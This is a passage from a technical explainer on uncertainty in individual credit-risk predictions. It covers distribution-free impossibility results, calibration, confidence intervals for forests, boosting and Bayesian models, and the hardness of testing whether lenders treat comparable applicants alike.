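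The proof uses two worlds that produce the same records, like the earlier pair in which either everyone had a chance of 0.18 or 18% of people were certain to default. One world is the original population. The other is a list of a billion people drawn from it, with each person's outcome fixed in advance. Suppose 500 loans and one new person are drawn from the list. No two people on the list share a profile, so the default rate at each profile is exactly 0 or 1, and the interval has to contain the new person's rate 90% of the time. These draws look just like draws from the original population unless the same person comes up twice, which has a probability of about 1 in 8,000. So in the original population, the interval must contain the new person's outcome with probability at least 90% minus 1 in 8,000. A longer list makes the amount subtracted as small as one likes.

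The same argument covers cases in between, where each person on the list has a private probability of default instead of a fixed outcome. These cases determine how long the intervals have to be. The private probabilities can vary in any way, provided they average p at every profile in the original population. The interval then has to contain the private probability at least 90% of the time.

Suppose p is 0.5 for everyone and the private probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that an interval contains a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 equals the interval's length, so a 90% interval must have an average length of at least 0.9.

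Suppose p is 0.1 for everyone and the lender wants 95% intervals. Suppose also that 80% of people have a private probability of 0 and the other 20% have private probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the average 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Even if the interval always contains 0, that accounts for only 0.80 of the required 0.95. The other 0.15 has to come from the 20%, so the average length is at least 0.15/0.2 = 0.75.

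For intervals with coverage 1 − α, the minimum average length is 1 − α/(2p) when p is between α and 0.5, and p/(2α) when p is below α. When p is above 0.5, 1 − p replaces p in these formulas. Neither formula depends on the sample size n.

| Everyone's probability of default | Minimum average length, 90% interval | Minimum average length, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
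| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With data on only 500 loans, the applicant with an estimated risk of 0.18 had a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.27, a length of 0.15. Most of that precision came from assuming that the logistic formula was correct. Without assumptions about the data, the minimum length is smaller for rare outcomes, but a 95% interval for a risk of 0.02 must still be ten times as long as the risk.

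Barber also constructed a procedure whose intervals approach the minimum length as the data grow, provided the lender has a model that estimates the probabilities well. The guarantee is still of little use here. If everyone's probability is 0.1, the 95% interval is the whole range from 0 to 1 about half the time and otherwise runs from 0 to a random point. If everyone's probability is 0.5, the 90% interval is the whole range 90% of the time and empty otherwise.

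The same difficulty affects a check that a regulator might reasonably ask for, an upper limit, valid for any population, on the average gap between a model's estimated probabilities and the correct ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, when profiles never repeat, in 95% of samples a 95% limit of this kind will be at least as large as the average of p(1 − p), where p is a person's correct probability. If everyone's probability is 0.18, that average is about 0.15, even if the model is perfect and no matter how many loans the auditor checks.

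An interval for the average outcome at a profile has similar limits when the outcome is a number in a known range, such as the share of a loan that the lender recovers. If the outcome has no upper or lower bound, even the average of the whole population has no distribution-free interval of finite expected length, because a very rare and very large value could move the average by any amount without appearing in the sample.

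### When profiles repeat

Barber's limits on intervals for a default probability apply only when profiles rarely or never repeat. If a lender records only a few broad categories, it may have 1,000 past borrowers with exactly the same profile as the applicant. The default rate among them, plus or minus 4.3 percentage points, is then a valid 95% interval in any population. Sharper formulas give a narrower interval.

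Repeated profiles help because they distinguish the two cases in Barber's proof. If the profile determines whether a person defaults, two people with the same profile always have the same outcome, but if each has an independent 50% chance of default, their outcomes match only half the time.

Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, showed how much repetition is necessary. Let M be the number of distinct profiles that account for most of the population. If M is much larger than n², a sample of n people contains hardly any pairs with the same profile, and the intervals cannot shrink. If M is much smaller than n², the shortest possible length is proportional to M^(1/4)/√n, so the intervals can shrink even when most profiles never appear in the sample. For example, with 10,000 loans and a million equally common profiles, about 50 pairs of borrowers will share a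 profile.

Lee and Barber's method starts from a model the lender has fitted to separate data. For each profile that occurs at least twice, it squares the gap between the model's prediction and the average outcome, then subtracts the part that chance would explain. The total estimates the model's squared error, which the method turns into a single margin for everybody. With a bad model, the intervals are wider but still valid.

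This takes an enormous amount of data. By Lee and Barber's formula, with a million equally common profiles and a million loans, the 90% interval would still be the whole range from 0 to 1, even if the model were perfect. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics produce about a million possible profiles. Many combinations are rare, so the effective number is smaller, but a file that also records income and debts to the dollar is close to unique. Lee and Barber also show that knowing exactly how common each profile is would not reduce the minimum length of the interval, because the uncertainty is about the outcomes at each profile.

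A lender can group people so that many share the same profile, for instance by dividing them into ten bands by credit score. With 1,000 borrowers in each band, the default rate in each is known to within 4.3 points. But this rate is an average over the band. It is the right quantity to estimate if an applicant argues that the lender overrates the risk of everyone with their score. It doesn't help an applicant who argues that the score overlooks something unusual in their file, because the average includes people who lack that feature.

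### What smoothness buys

Another way to get shorter intervals is to assume that similar people have similar risks. Suppose that a small change in a person's characteristics changes their risk by no more than a known amount. Past borrowers who resemble an applicant then provide information about the applicant's risk, and the analyst can calculate the largest bias that their differences from the applicant could cause. Adding that bias to the margin of error avoids the undercoverage that comes from tuning a flexible model for accuracy alone.

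The number of loans needed for an accurate estimate depends on the number of characteristics, d. If there is a limit on how fast risk can change, the estimation error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(2+d)). Halving the error then takes 8 times as many loans with one characteristic and about 4,000 times as many with ten. A stronger assumption, that the slope also changes gradually, gives the rate n^(−2/(4+d)), which still means 128 times as many loans with ten characteristics. Halving the error of a correctly specified logistic regression takes only four times as many. Real data can require fewer loans than the figures for ten characteristics suggest. If the ten are so closely related that three numbers would describe them all, the rate can be the one for three.

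The analyst also has to know how smooth the risk is, and she usually doesn't. Ideally, an interval would be valid even if risk were not smooth, but short if it were. Statisticians call such an interval adaptive. Barber's survey of earlier work cites a 1997 proof by Low that an interval for one given profile cannot be adaptive. The reason is again that two worlds can produce nearly identical data. In one, the risk curve is smooth. In the other, the same curve has a bump near the applicant's profile, small enough for the noise to hide it. An interval that is valid in the world with the bump has to reach the top of the bump. Since the data look the same, the interval has to be just as wide in the world without it.

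With one characteristic and 10,000 loans, an analyst who assumes that the slope of the risk curve changes gradually gets an interval with a length on the order of 0.025. If she makes only the weaker assumption, the length is about 0.046, even when the actual curve is smoother. The less smoothness she assumes, the more slowly the intervals shrink as the number of loans grows, and with no smoothness assumption they stop shrinking, as in Barber's theorem.

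Cross-validation doesn't solve this problem. It can find an amount of smoothing that predicts well on average, but the average error can be low even if the risk curve has a bump at one particular profile. Relaxing the guarantee to cover most profiles instead of each one helps somewhat. According to Barber, the interval can then adapt to risk curves up to twice as smooth as the analyst assumed.

### Are the worst cases contrived?

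A lender could fairly object that the populations used in these proofs are unrealistic, since people who earn $60,000 and $60,001 do not have opposite outcomes, and one borrower in a million does not secretly earn $50 million. This is a good reason to use methods that assume smoothness, but the resulting interval is only as reliable as that assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that no finite sample can certify that a risk curve is smooth, since a very jagged curve could have produced the same points. A short interval for one person's risk therefore depends on an assumption about how risk varies between people, and the other side in a dispute is entitled to ask what that assumption is.

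The assumption is more believable for some characteristics and outcomes than for others. Default risk plausibly changes gradually with debt and income, although it may jump, for example, where a person loses eligibility for a benefit. For postcodes or occupation codes, it is unclear what it would mean for two people to be close.

The lender's own decisions often violate the assumption, because a deployed model with a cut-off refuses everyone on one side of it and approves everyone on the other, so the probability of refusal for any given file is exactly 0 or 1. The supposedly contrived case in Barber's proof therefore occurs in practice. If every file is unique, an auditor who has only the records and makes no assumptions can't distinguish such a rule from loan officers who decide by tossing coins. For a similar reason, she can't test without assumptions whether refusals depend on group membership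 once the rest of the file is known. She would learn much more by seeing the lender decide the same file twice.

### Calibration and individual probability

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual default rates, is easier to guarantee because it concerns everyone with the same score instead of everyone with the same profile. It is a weak requirement on its own, because a lender that gave every applicant the overall default rate as a score would be perfectly calibrated. A lender can improve the calibration of an existing model by sorting fresh cases into bands by score and replacing the scores in each band with that band's observed default rate.

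An auditor can check a model's calibration by bands of scores without assumptions about the population. With 10,000 fresh cases, she can be 95% confident that the average gap between predicted and actual default rates across the bands is at most 0.024 above the gap she measured. She cannot bound the gap this way for individual scores if they vary continuously, and that gap can be large even when the measured gap across bands is small.

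In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, half of a population is certain to default, the other half is certain to repay, and a model gives everyone a score of 0.5. These scores are perfectly calibrated. If the scores are then spread between 0.4995 and 0.5005, with the middle half belonging to the people who will default, each score corresponds to a default rate of 0 or 1, and the average calibration error rises to 0.5. An auditor who split the scores into two bands at 0.5 would find an error of only 0.00025. Rounding the scores to a limited number of values before using them avoids the problem, because each value then recurs often enough to check.

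Researchers disagree about whether these numbers describe an individual. Dawid accepts a group's rate as a reasonable figure for one member if the analyst can regard that person as exchangeable with the rest of the group, the same condition that conformal prediction needs. But he calls the result an "individualized risk" and questions whether it is an individual risk, because choosing another group would give a different number, as with the student Karl.

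Dwork and colleagues suppose that each person has a true probability, and ask only that outcomes drawn from the predicted probabilities be hard to tell apart from outcomes drawn from the true ones. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) sets out the basic definition, which uses a list of tests fixed in advance. Each test receives a randomly drawn person and an outcome, which comes from either the person's true probability or the predicted one, and outputs yes or no. The predictions satisfy outcome indistinguishability if, for every test on the list, the chance of a "yes" differs by at most ε between the two cases.

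One test might return yes if the person belongs to a certain group and defaults. For a model to pass, the group's share of the population, multiplied by the error in the group's average predicted risk, must be at most ε. If ε is 0.01 and the group makes up half of all applicants, its average predicted risk can be wrong by at most 0.02. If the group makes up 5% of applicants, the error can be as large as 0.2. Keeping the error low for small groups therefore requires a much smaller ε, and more data.

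This approach doesn't require knowing whether the true probabilities are all 0 or 1. Even if every applicant's outcome is already fixed, predicting 0.18 for all of them can still pass every test on the list, provided that none of the tests can identify who will default. A prediction of 0.18 then means only that none of the listed tests can refute it.

Two models can both pass calibration checks on a short list of groups and still disagree about a person. Suppose that half of a lender's applicants have high debts, half have late payments, and the two are unrelated. The default rate is 5% for people with neither, 15% for people with only one, and 37% for people with both. A model that uses only debts predicts a risk of 26% for everyone with high debts and 10% for everyone else. A model that uses only payment records predicts 26% for people with late payments and 10% for the rest. Both are perfectly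 calibrated. For an applicant with high debts and no late payments, the first model predicts 26% and the second predicts 10%, so with a cut-off of 20% the lender's choice of model decides whether the applicant gets the loan.

Dawid's result that forecasters with the same information must eventually agree does not settle this, because it applies only to forecasters who pass every check that someone could specify in advance, over an unlimited run of cases. But the applicant can propose one more check, on people with high debts and clean payment records. Both models fail it, because the default rate in that group is 15%.

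## Which learned models come with valid confidence intervals?

Researchers have built short intervals for random forests, some versions of boosting and a few other learned models. These intervals rely on assumptions about how risk varies between people. Most also require a change to the algorithm, so a lender usually can't add one to the model it already uses. Some are intervals for the true average outcome among people with the applicant's profile. Others are for the average prediction the algorithm would give if someone reran it many times on fresh data, and these can contain that average exactly as often as stated and still leave out the applicant's risk.

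### Random forests

A decision tree estimates an applicant's risk of default by averaging the outcomes of past loans in the same leaf. If the leaf holds ten loans and two ended in default, the estimate is 0.20. Each of those ten loans has a weight of 1/10, and the lender's other 490 loans have a weight of zero. A forest averages many trees, so its estimate is also a weighted average of past outcomes, with the most weight on the loans that most often share a leaf with the applicant.

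The ordinary standard error of an average fails here because the splits depend on the data and because the neighbours differ from the applicant, which biases the average.

Honest trees solve the problem with the splits by using one part of their data to choose the splits and another to compute the leaf averages. Each tree divides its loans differently, so across the forest every loan serves both purposes.

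The theory also requires subsampling, in which each tree gets a random k of the n loans. The forest then approximates an average over all possible subsamples of that size. Such averages tend to follow a normal distribution around their own expected value, provided that no single loan matters too much. With very many trees, the variance is about

(k²/n) × Var(g)

where g is the change in a tree's expected prediction that results from putting one particular loan in its subsample. This is at most about k/n times the variance of a single tree.

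An analyst can estimate the variance from the trees she already has. For each loan, she computes the covariance, across trees, between whether a tree used the loan and what it predicted for the applicant. She squares these covariances and adds them up. This method, the infinitesimal jackknife, needs a lot of trees because each covariance contains simulation noise. According to *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging* (RoyChowdhury and Lam, 2026), the number of trees has to grow like n^1.5, where n is the number of loans, or like n with a bias correction. For 10,000 loans, that means something like a million trees without the correction and 10,000 with it.

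Wager and Athey proved the best-known result for forests. Under their conditions, an honest forest's prediction follows a normal distribution in large samples, and the jackknife estimates its variance correctly. The subsample size must grow like n^β, where n is the sample size and β lies between a minimum value and 1. Large subsamples give small leaves, which keep the bias small compared with the standard error, so the interval can cover the true average outcome and not just the forest's average prediction.

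Large subsamples also make the trees more alike, so averaging them removes less noise. With 10,000 loans and β = 0.9, each tree uses about 4,000 loans, and the forest's variance can be up to 40% of a single tree's. The minimum β rises with the number of variables, because a loan's neighbours are further away when loans can differ in more ways. If the lender adds variables but not loans, the bias grows relative to the standard error and coverage falls, as it does with simple local averaging. Irrelevant variables affect trees less than they affect simple local averaging, because trees can mostly avoid splitting on them.

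A causal forest has the same structure but estimates an effect. Suppose a lender sent payment reminders to some borrowers and not to others. Within each leaf, a tree compares the default rates of the two groups, and the forest averages these differences to estimate the average effect of a reminder on people with a given profile. The interval needs the same conditions as before. In addition, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone received a reminder must be unrelated to whether they would have defaulted without one. If officers sent reminders for reasons missing from the file, the estimate would be wrong in the same way as the auditor's regression without savings.

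### The forest that the lender already has

Most forests in use are neither honest nor built for this theory. O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, starts from an identity that holds for ordinary forests too. If B is the number of trees, σ² the variance of one tree's prediction, and C the covariance between two trees grown on the same data, then

variance of the forest = σ²/B + C × (B − 1)/B

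More trees shrink the first term but not the second. Suppose σ² is 0.04 and C is 0.004. Going from 500 trees to 5,000 lowers the standard error of the predicted risk only from 0.064 to 0.063. For an applicant with a predicted risk of 0.18, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.31 in either case. An analyst who divided the standard deviation across the 500 trees by √500, as if the trees were independent, would report 0.16 to 0.20, and her interval would keep narrowing toward zero width as she added trees.

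The covariance C exists because the trees reuse loans. In a standard forest, each tree uses about 63% of the loans, so two trees share any given loan about 40% of the time. O'Connell proves that this reuse alone keeps C above zero. He also argues that trees grown on separate loans would still have a covariance because they find similar splits, but this is doubtful. If the outcomes of separate loans are independent, so are the errors of the two trees, and similar splits can only give them the same bias.

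O'Connell estimates C by simulation. For a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst draws an artificial outcome for each past borrower from the forest's predicted probability. She grows two forests on these artificial outcomes with different random seeds and records both predictions for the applicant. She repeats this with fresh artificial outcomes, 150 times in O'Connell's tests, and computes the covariance between the two sets of predictions. Because the seeds are independent, the noise from using a limited number of trees cancels out.

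The main coverage tests used 400 cases with 10 variables and 200 cases with 30 variables. Nominal 95% intervals for a person's probability covered the true value 94.9% and 95.0% of the time, averaged over 400 profiles. Prediction intervals for numerical outcomes covered 94.2% and 94.5%. Intervals based on the infinitesimal jackknife covered about 78% to 79% of the probabilities and 90% of the numerical outcomes. That comparison doesn't test Wager and Athey's method, because O'Connell applied the jackknife to standard forests, which lack the honest, subsampled trees that the method's theory requires.

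The good results for probabilities may not carry over to other data. O'Connell's interval accounts for the forest's variance but not its bias, and he leaves formal coverage results to future work. By Barber's theorem, no method can produce valid intervals this short for every population, so the coverage must depend on features of the simulated data. Coverage also varied between people, falling below 95% for those whose predictions had a low covariance C and rising above 95% for those with a high C.

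### Covering the forest's own average

RoyChowdhury and Lam avoid estimating a variance formula at all. Their cheap bootstrap has three steps:

1. The analyst fits the forest and records its prediction for the applicant.
2. She draws n loans at random from the lender's n loans, with replacement, refits the whole forest and records the new prediction. She does this B times (B now counts refits, not trees).
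3. She computes S, the square root of the average squared gap between the new predictions and the original one. The interval is the original prediction plus or minus t × S.

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with B degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval, it is 12.7 with one refit and 2.57 with five, compared with 1.96 for an unlimited number. A single refit is enough for valid coverage, but five give much narrower intervals. In simulations with up to 4,000 cases, coverage approached 95% as the sample grew, even with few refits.

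The intervals are for the forest's average prediction, meaning the average of what trees each trained on k random loans from the population would predict for this applicant. RoyChowdhury and Lam knew the true value at the test point in their simulation was 0, but they measured how often the intervals contained the average prediction instead. They state that their intervals do not account for the difference between the two.

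That gap need not shrink with more data. Their proof for forests assumes that the applicant's leaf always contains at least a fixed share of the tree's loans. Suppose this share is a fifth, and default risk rises evenly from 5% for the least indebted borrowers to 45% for the most indebted. For the most indebted applicant, every tree then averages over at least the top fifth of borrowers, whose mean risk is 41%. With millions of loans, the interval would narrow around a value of 41% or less and exclude the true risk of 45%.

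The proof also requires k to grow more slowly than the fourth root of n, which is 10 when n is 10,000. The theory therefore describes trees far smaller than those lenders usually grow, though the simulations also worked with larger subsamples.

An interval for the average prediction is still useful for questions about the training procedure. If a lender's cut-off lies well outside the interval, a forest trained on a different set of past loans would usually have put the applicant on the same side of the cut-off. The lender can't use the interval to defend the accuracy of the score.

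### Boosting as a weighted average

Ordinary boosting fits each tree to the current errors and adds a fraction of that tree to the model, so each tree depends on all the earlier ones. Researchers have proposed many ways to quantify the uncertainty of boosted models, including quantile regression and nearest-neighbour methods. Fang, Tan and Hooker (2025) found in *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* that most of these methods lack formal guarantees.

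They build on Boulevard, a method in which Zhou and Hooker replaced the sum of trees with an average. After b rounds, the model is λ times the average of the b trees, so each new tree changes the model less and the model converges. This makes early stopping unnecessary, which removes one of the data-driven choices that ordinary standard errors ignore.

A short calculation shows where the model settles. A tree replaces each borrower's number with the average in their leaf. Let K be the matrix that does this averaging for a typical tree, so that its entries record how much weight each borrower gives to every other. If the model has settled at fitted values f̂, the errors are y − f̂, a new tree turns them into K(y − f̂) on average, and the model has to equal λ times that:

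f̂ = λK(y − f̂), which gives f̂ = (λ⁻¹I + K)⁻¹Ky

Here I is the identity matrix. The result is a kernel ridge regression, a standard method that predicts each person's outcome from those of similar people, where K measures similarity. Its prediction for an applicant is a weighted sum of past outcomes. If the weights don't depend on the noise in those outcomes, the prediction is approximately normal with a standard error of σ‖r‖, where σ is the noise level and ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For example, a weight of 1/25 on each of 25 borrowers gives ‖r‖ = 0.2.

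The same equation explains why Boulevard recovers at most half of the signal. If the true pattern f is smooth enough that local averaging barely changes it, then f̂ = λ(f − f̂), so f̂ = f × λ/(1 + λ). This is at most half of f because λ is at most 1. When λ = 1 and the model has recovered half of f, the errors contain the other half, so each new tree also fits half and the average does not change. The analyst can multiply the result by (1 + λ)/λ to correct for this, but that multiplies the noise too.

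Fang and colleagues offer two remedies. One uses dropout: the algorithm ignores each earlier tree with some probability when it computes the errors, but still divides by the full number of trees. If it keeps a share q of the trees, the equation becomes f̂ = λ(f − qf̂), and the model recovers λ/(1 + λq) of the signal. With λ = 1 and q = 0.1, that is 91%, so the correction factor is only 1.1. They calculate that dropout can reduce the variance of the corrected prediction by a factor of up to four. The reduction is largest when the algorithm drops nearly every tree, which makes it almost a random forest because each tree then fits the original outcomes.

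In the parallel version, the algorithm grows m trees per round and keeps a separate running average for each position in the round. The tree in each position fits what the other m − 1 averages leave unexplained. If every average settles at g, then g = f − (m − 1)g, so g = f/m, and the m averages add up to f without any correction. However, this version was sometimes unstable on real data sets.

The normal limit for both versions depends on several assumptions:

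- The shape of each tree must be independent of the outcomes that fill its leaves. The analyst can arrange this by recomputing the leaf values on separate data, much as in an honest forest.
- After some round, the algorithm must draw every tree's shape independently from one fixed distribution, so it can no longer adapt its splits to the remaining errors.
- The true pattern must have a limit on how fast it changes, and the leaves must shrink at a suitable rate as the data grow.
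- The noise must have the same variance for everyone.

Fang and colleagues' method assumes equal variance, so it can't be used directly for yes-or-no outcomes such as default. They list classification among the problems still to solve. For now, the method suits a lender that predicts a number, such as an applicant's income.

### Three intervals around one prediction

Suppose the model predicts an income of $60,000 for an applicant, σ is $5,000 and ‖r‖ is 0.2, after any correction. The standard error is then $1,000. Fang and colleagues construct three 95% intervals from these numbers.

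| Interval | What it should contain | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Average income of people with this profile | ± 1.96 σ‖r‖ | $58,040 to $61,960 |
| Reproduction | Prediction of another model trained on a new sample | ± 1.96 √2 σ‖r‖ | $57,230 to $62,770 |
| Prediction | This applicant's own future income | ± 1.96 σ√(1 + ‖r‖²) | $50,010 to $69,990 |

The reproduction interval is √2 times as wide as the confidence interval because it compares two models, and the difference between two independent estimates has twice the variance of either one. If the lender requires a predicted income of $58,000, the confidence interval supports the conclusion that people like this applicant earn more than that on average. But $58,000 lies inside the reproduction interval, so a model trained on another sample of the same size could plausibly have turned the applicant down.

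A reproduction interval is also easier to justify theoretically, because the original model and its replacement would share most of their bias. The interval can therefore be valid for a retrained model's prediction even when both models are wrong about the applicant.

Fang and colleagues tested their intervals on a standard artificial function with 30 trained models and 100 test points. The prediction intervals did well after the researchers stretched or shrank them to fit a calibration set, an idea borrowed from conformal prediction. The reproduction intervals missed their nominal coverage. The confidence intervals also missed it when the researchers measured coverage at individual points instead of averaging over all of them. Coverage at a person's own profile is what matters in a dispute about that person.

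The theory also implies that the standard error shrinks very slowly, at the rate n^(−1/(2(d + 1))) for d variables. With ten variables, halving it would take about four million times as many cases, while the best possible method under the same smoothness assumption would need about 4,000 times as many. Fang and colleagues expect that a better analysis could give a faster rate, because trees adapt to the variables that matter.

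One test of variable importance compares two boosted models. The analyst splits the training data in half and fits one model with all the variables to the first half and another without the variable of interest to the second. She then compares their predictions for new cases. If the variable adds nothing, the differences follow a normal distribution with known covariances, and a weighted sum of their squares follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the p-value. In simulations, the false-alarm rate stayed close to its target and the power rose with the sample size. Each setting had only 30 trials, however, so an estimated false-alarm rate near 5% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

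### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine is a boosted model that learns a separate curve for each variable and adds the curves up, so a lender can plot how much late payments or debt contribute to every score. Microsoft's widely used software for these models estimates uncertainty by refitting the model to resampled data, which is slow and has not been proven to give valid confidence intervals.

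*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the averaging idea to each curve. The estimate of each curve is then asymptotically normal at every point, which gives a confidence interval for a single effect, such as the contribution of two late payments relative to the average borrower. Summing the curves gives an interval for the whole prediction. Prediction and reproduction intervals follow as before.

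A model that adds up separate curves needs much less data. The standard error of each curve shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases, however many variables the model has. The algorithm also groups each variable into a few hundred bins, so the computation needed for an interval does not depend on the number of cases.

Additive models assume that variables do not interact. In the earlier example with debts and late payments, the best additive model predicts a default rate of 18% for an applicant with high debts and a clean payment record, but the correct rate is 15%. As the data grew, the model's confidence interval would therefore narrow around 18% instead of 15%.

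The fastest version of the algorithm also needs the variables to be almost unrelated to each other. Fang and colleagues call this a strong condition and offer a second version, similar to the parallel method above, with a milder one. It requires the overlap between the smoothing patterns of any two variables to stay below 1/(p − 1), where p is the number of variables, or about 0.05 with 20 variables. They checked this on data and found it plausible, but the overlapping characteristics in a credit file could violate it.

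In simulations with 1,000 cases and 5 to 20 variables, the second version's 95% intervals had coverage between 94.5% and 95.1%. Intervals from resampling the standard software had coverage of only 29% to 51%. This comparison probably exaggerates the failure of resampling, because a resampling interval for an average isn't meant to contain new outcomes. The standard model's typical error rose only from 0.51 to 0.58 as the number of variables quadrupled, which suggests that most of the error was noise in new outcomes. The standard model predicted better, with a typical error of 0.58 at 20 variables against 1.00 for the new method.

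On four real data sets with about 95 to 127 variables, coverage was between 94.8% and 95.6%. One data set records company bankruptcies in Taiwan, a yes-or-no outcome that the method treats as a number. When failures are rare, intervals around low predictions can contain 0 but not 1 for almost every company. They then cover the outcomes of the survivors and miss most of the failures, but overall coverage is still high.

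An additive model built from smooth curves called splines is simpler than one built from trees, and ordinary software already reports an interval around each curve. The model can also handle yes-or-no outcomes. The intervals have a Bayesian derivation, but statisticians have also studied how often they contain the true curve. Nychka found in 1988 that this coverage is close to its nominal level when averaged along a curve, though it can be lower at particular points, such as sharp bends.

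### Bayesian models

A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible risk patterns, and updates it with the data. The updated distribution gives a 95% credible interval, which contains the unknown quantity with 95% probability given the prior and the data. Popular Bayesian models include Gaussian processes, which put a prior directly on smooth functions, and Bayesian additive regression trees, which put one on sums of small trees.

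Credible intervals have exact coverage on average over the prior, but their coverage for a given person can be quite different. Suppose that applicants' true log-odds of default vary around the population average with a standard deviation of 1, and that the data estimate each applicant's log-odds with a standard error of 1. The best Bayesian estimate is halfway between the estimate from the data and the population average, and the 95% credible interval extends 1.39 either way. Across all applicants, 95% of these intervals contain the true value, but the share is 99% for applicants who are exactly average, 78% for those two standard deviations from the average, and 41% for those three standard deviations away.

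Coverage is lowest for people whose risk is unusual, and they have the most reason to complain that a score does not account for their circumstances. More data about each applicant would reduce the problem, but when the model is flexible and an applicant's file is unique, the prior still matters even in very large samples.

Boosting also has Bayesian versions. Fang, Tan and Hooker describe work showing that a randomised form of boosting approximates a Gaussian process. Sampling from the posterior this way requires rerunning the whole algorithm for every draw. A faster method takes its draws from within a single boosted model, but it has no formal guarantee.

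### Neural networks and tabular foundation models

The main theorems about neural networks cover the limiting case of extremely wide layers and very small training steps. In that case, training is nearly equivalent to kernel regression with a fixed kernel, and the predictions follow a normal distribution. Networks of practical size usually change their internal features during training, so the theorems describe them only approximately. Researchers have also applied the cheap bootstrap to ensembles of very large networks.

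In practice, most analysts use heuristics. A deep ensemble is a handful of networks trained on the same data from different random seeds, and analysts use the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout uses the spread of repeated predictions from one network, with random units switched off each time. The spread between seeds leaves out the variation that comes from the sample of loans, just as the spread between a forest's trees does. Retraining on resampled loans would include it but take much more computation. None of these methods detects an error that all the networks share, such as missing a risk because few past borrowers resembled the applicant.

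A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, is a large network that its developers train once on millions of artificial data sets. A lender gives it a table of past loans and a new application, and it returns a prediction without further training. Its original training makes it approximate a Bayesian analysis whose prior is the mixture of artificial data sets, and in theory a perfectly trained model would match that analysis exactly. Whether the result suits a lender depends on how closely its loans resemble the artificial data.

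For a yes-or-no outcome, the model ordinarily outputs a single probability without showing how uncertain it is. The output is 0.18 whether an applicant's default rate almost certainly lies between 0.17 and 0.19 or could lie anywhere between 0.02 and 0.50 with an average of 0.18. An analyst can rerun the model on resampled loans to see how much the output changes, but any bias from the artificial data stays the same in every run.

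### How the methods compare

A lender or auditor choosing between these methods has to check which quantity the interval is meant to cover and whether the method applies to the model that made the decision. Fitting a new model with good intervals may give a better estimate of the applicant's risk, but it gives little information about the uncertainty of the score the lender used. Conformal prediction works with any of these models, but it targets the applicant's outcome rather than the risk.

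| Method | Target of the interval | Main assumptions | Unmodified off-the-shelf model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, subsampled forest with jackknife | True average outcome for a profile | Smooth risk, few variables that matter, large subsamples | No; needs specialised forest software |
| Causal forest | Average effect of a treatment for a profile | As above, and treatment unrelated to outcomes given the file | No; needs specialised forest software |
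| O'Connell's resampling | True probability, or a new numerical outcome | Small bias; realistic artificial outcomes; no coverage theorem | Yes, for ordinary forests |
| Cheap bootstrap | Forest's own average prediction | Very small subsamples, leaves with a fixed share of the data | Runs on any forest, but the proof covers few of them |
| Averaged boosting | True average outcome, new outcome, or a retrained model's prediction | Smooth pattern, equal noise, tree shapes independent of leaf outcomes | No; replaces standard boosting |
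| Averaged explainable boosting | Single effects, and the same three targets | As above, with no interactions and limited overlap between variables | No; replaces the standard version |
| Additive model with splines | Single effects and average outcome | No interactions unless the analyst adds them; smooth curves | Yes |
| Bayesian model | True average outcome, with coverage averaged over the prior | A prior that fits the population | Yes, if the model is already Bayesian |
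| Neural-network ensemble | Variation between random seeds | Heuristic for networks of practical size | Yes, if the lender can retrain the network |
| Tabular foundation model | The outcome; no interval for a yes-or-no risk | Data similar to the artificial training sets | Yes, but resampling is a heuristic |

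## Can machine learning be used to test whether comparable people are treated alike?

An auditor can use almost any learned model, provided it predicts well enough, to estimate the average difference in how a lender treats two groups whose files are alike, with a valid confidence interval. Some condition of this kind is necessary because no test of equal treatment works in every population.

The hypothesis she tests is that the decision is independent of the protected characteristic, given the other recorded variables:

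P(refused | group, rest of the file) = P(refused | rest of the file)

In words, applicants whose files are otherwise the same have the same chance of refusal whatever their group. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Whether the file holds the right variables for a fair comparison is a separate question, covered in the next section.

### No test works in every population

He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, give an example of how a conditional independence test can go wrong. C is a random number, A is its thirtieth decimal digit plus random noise, and B is the same digit plus separate noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, A and B have a correlation of about 0.89. The shared digit explains all of this correlation, so A and B are independent given C. But an analyst who never looks at the thirtieth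 place will find that C seems irrelevant and that A and B are strongly related, and she will wrongly reject conditional independence.

Shah and Peters (2019) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that every test has this problem. Among populations with continuous distributions, if a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% whenever the hypothesis is true, then its power is at most 5% whenever the hypothesis is false, whatever the sample size. Such a test is no better at detecting a false hypothesis than rejecting at random 5% of the time. The result also holds when only the control variables are continuous, so it covers an auditor who compares yes-or-no decisions between two groups while controlling for income and debt.

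The proof constructs a second population. Suppose officers at one lender refuse group B more often than group A when the files are the same. Now suppose another lender records each applicant's debt ratio to many more decimal places, and a distant digit is even for everyone in group A and odd for everyone in group B. At this lender the file determines the group, so the group adds no information and the hypothesis is true. The two sets of records differ only in digits too small to affect the test. A valid test must accept the hypothesis for the second lender at least 95% of the time, so it must do the same for the first.

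An auditor who knew which digit to check could easily tell the two lenders apart. But she has to choose her test before she knows the digit, and for any test there is a population in which group membership depends on a digit the test ignores.

Controlling for people's recorded characteristics makes the test difficult. Without controls, a researcher can test whether refusals are related to group by shuffling the group labels thousands of times and counting how often the shuffled data show a gap as large as the real one. This test is valid in any population. To control for what is in people's files, she can shuffle labels only among people whose files are identical, and when the characteristics are continuous, no two files are.

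### Tests that are valid only in the limit

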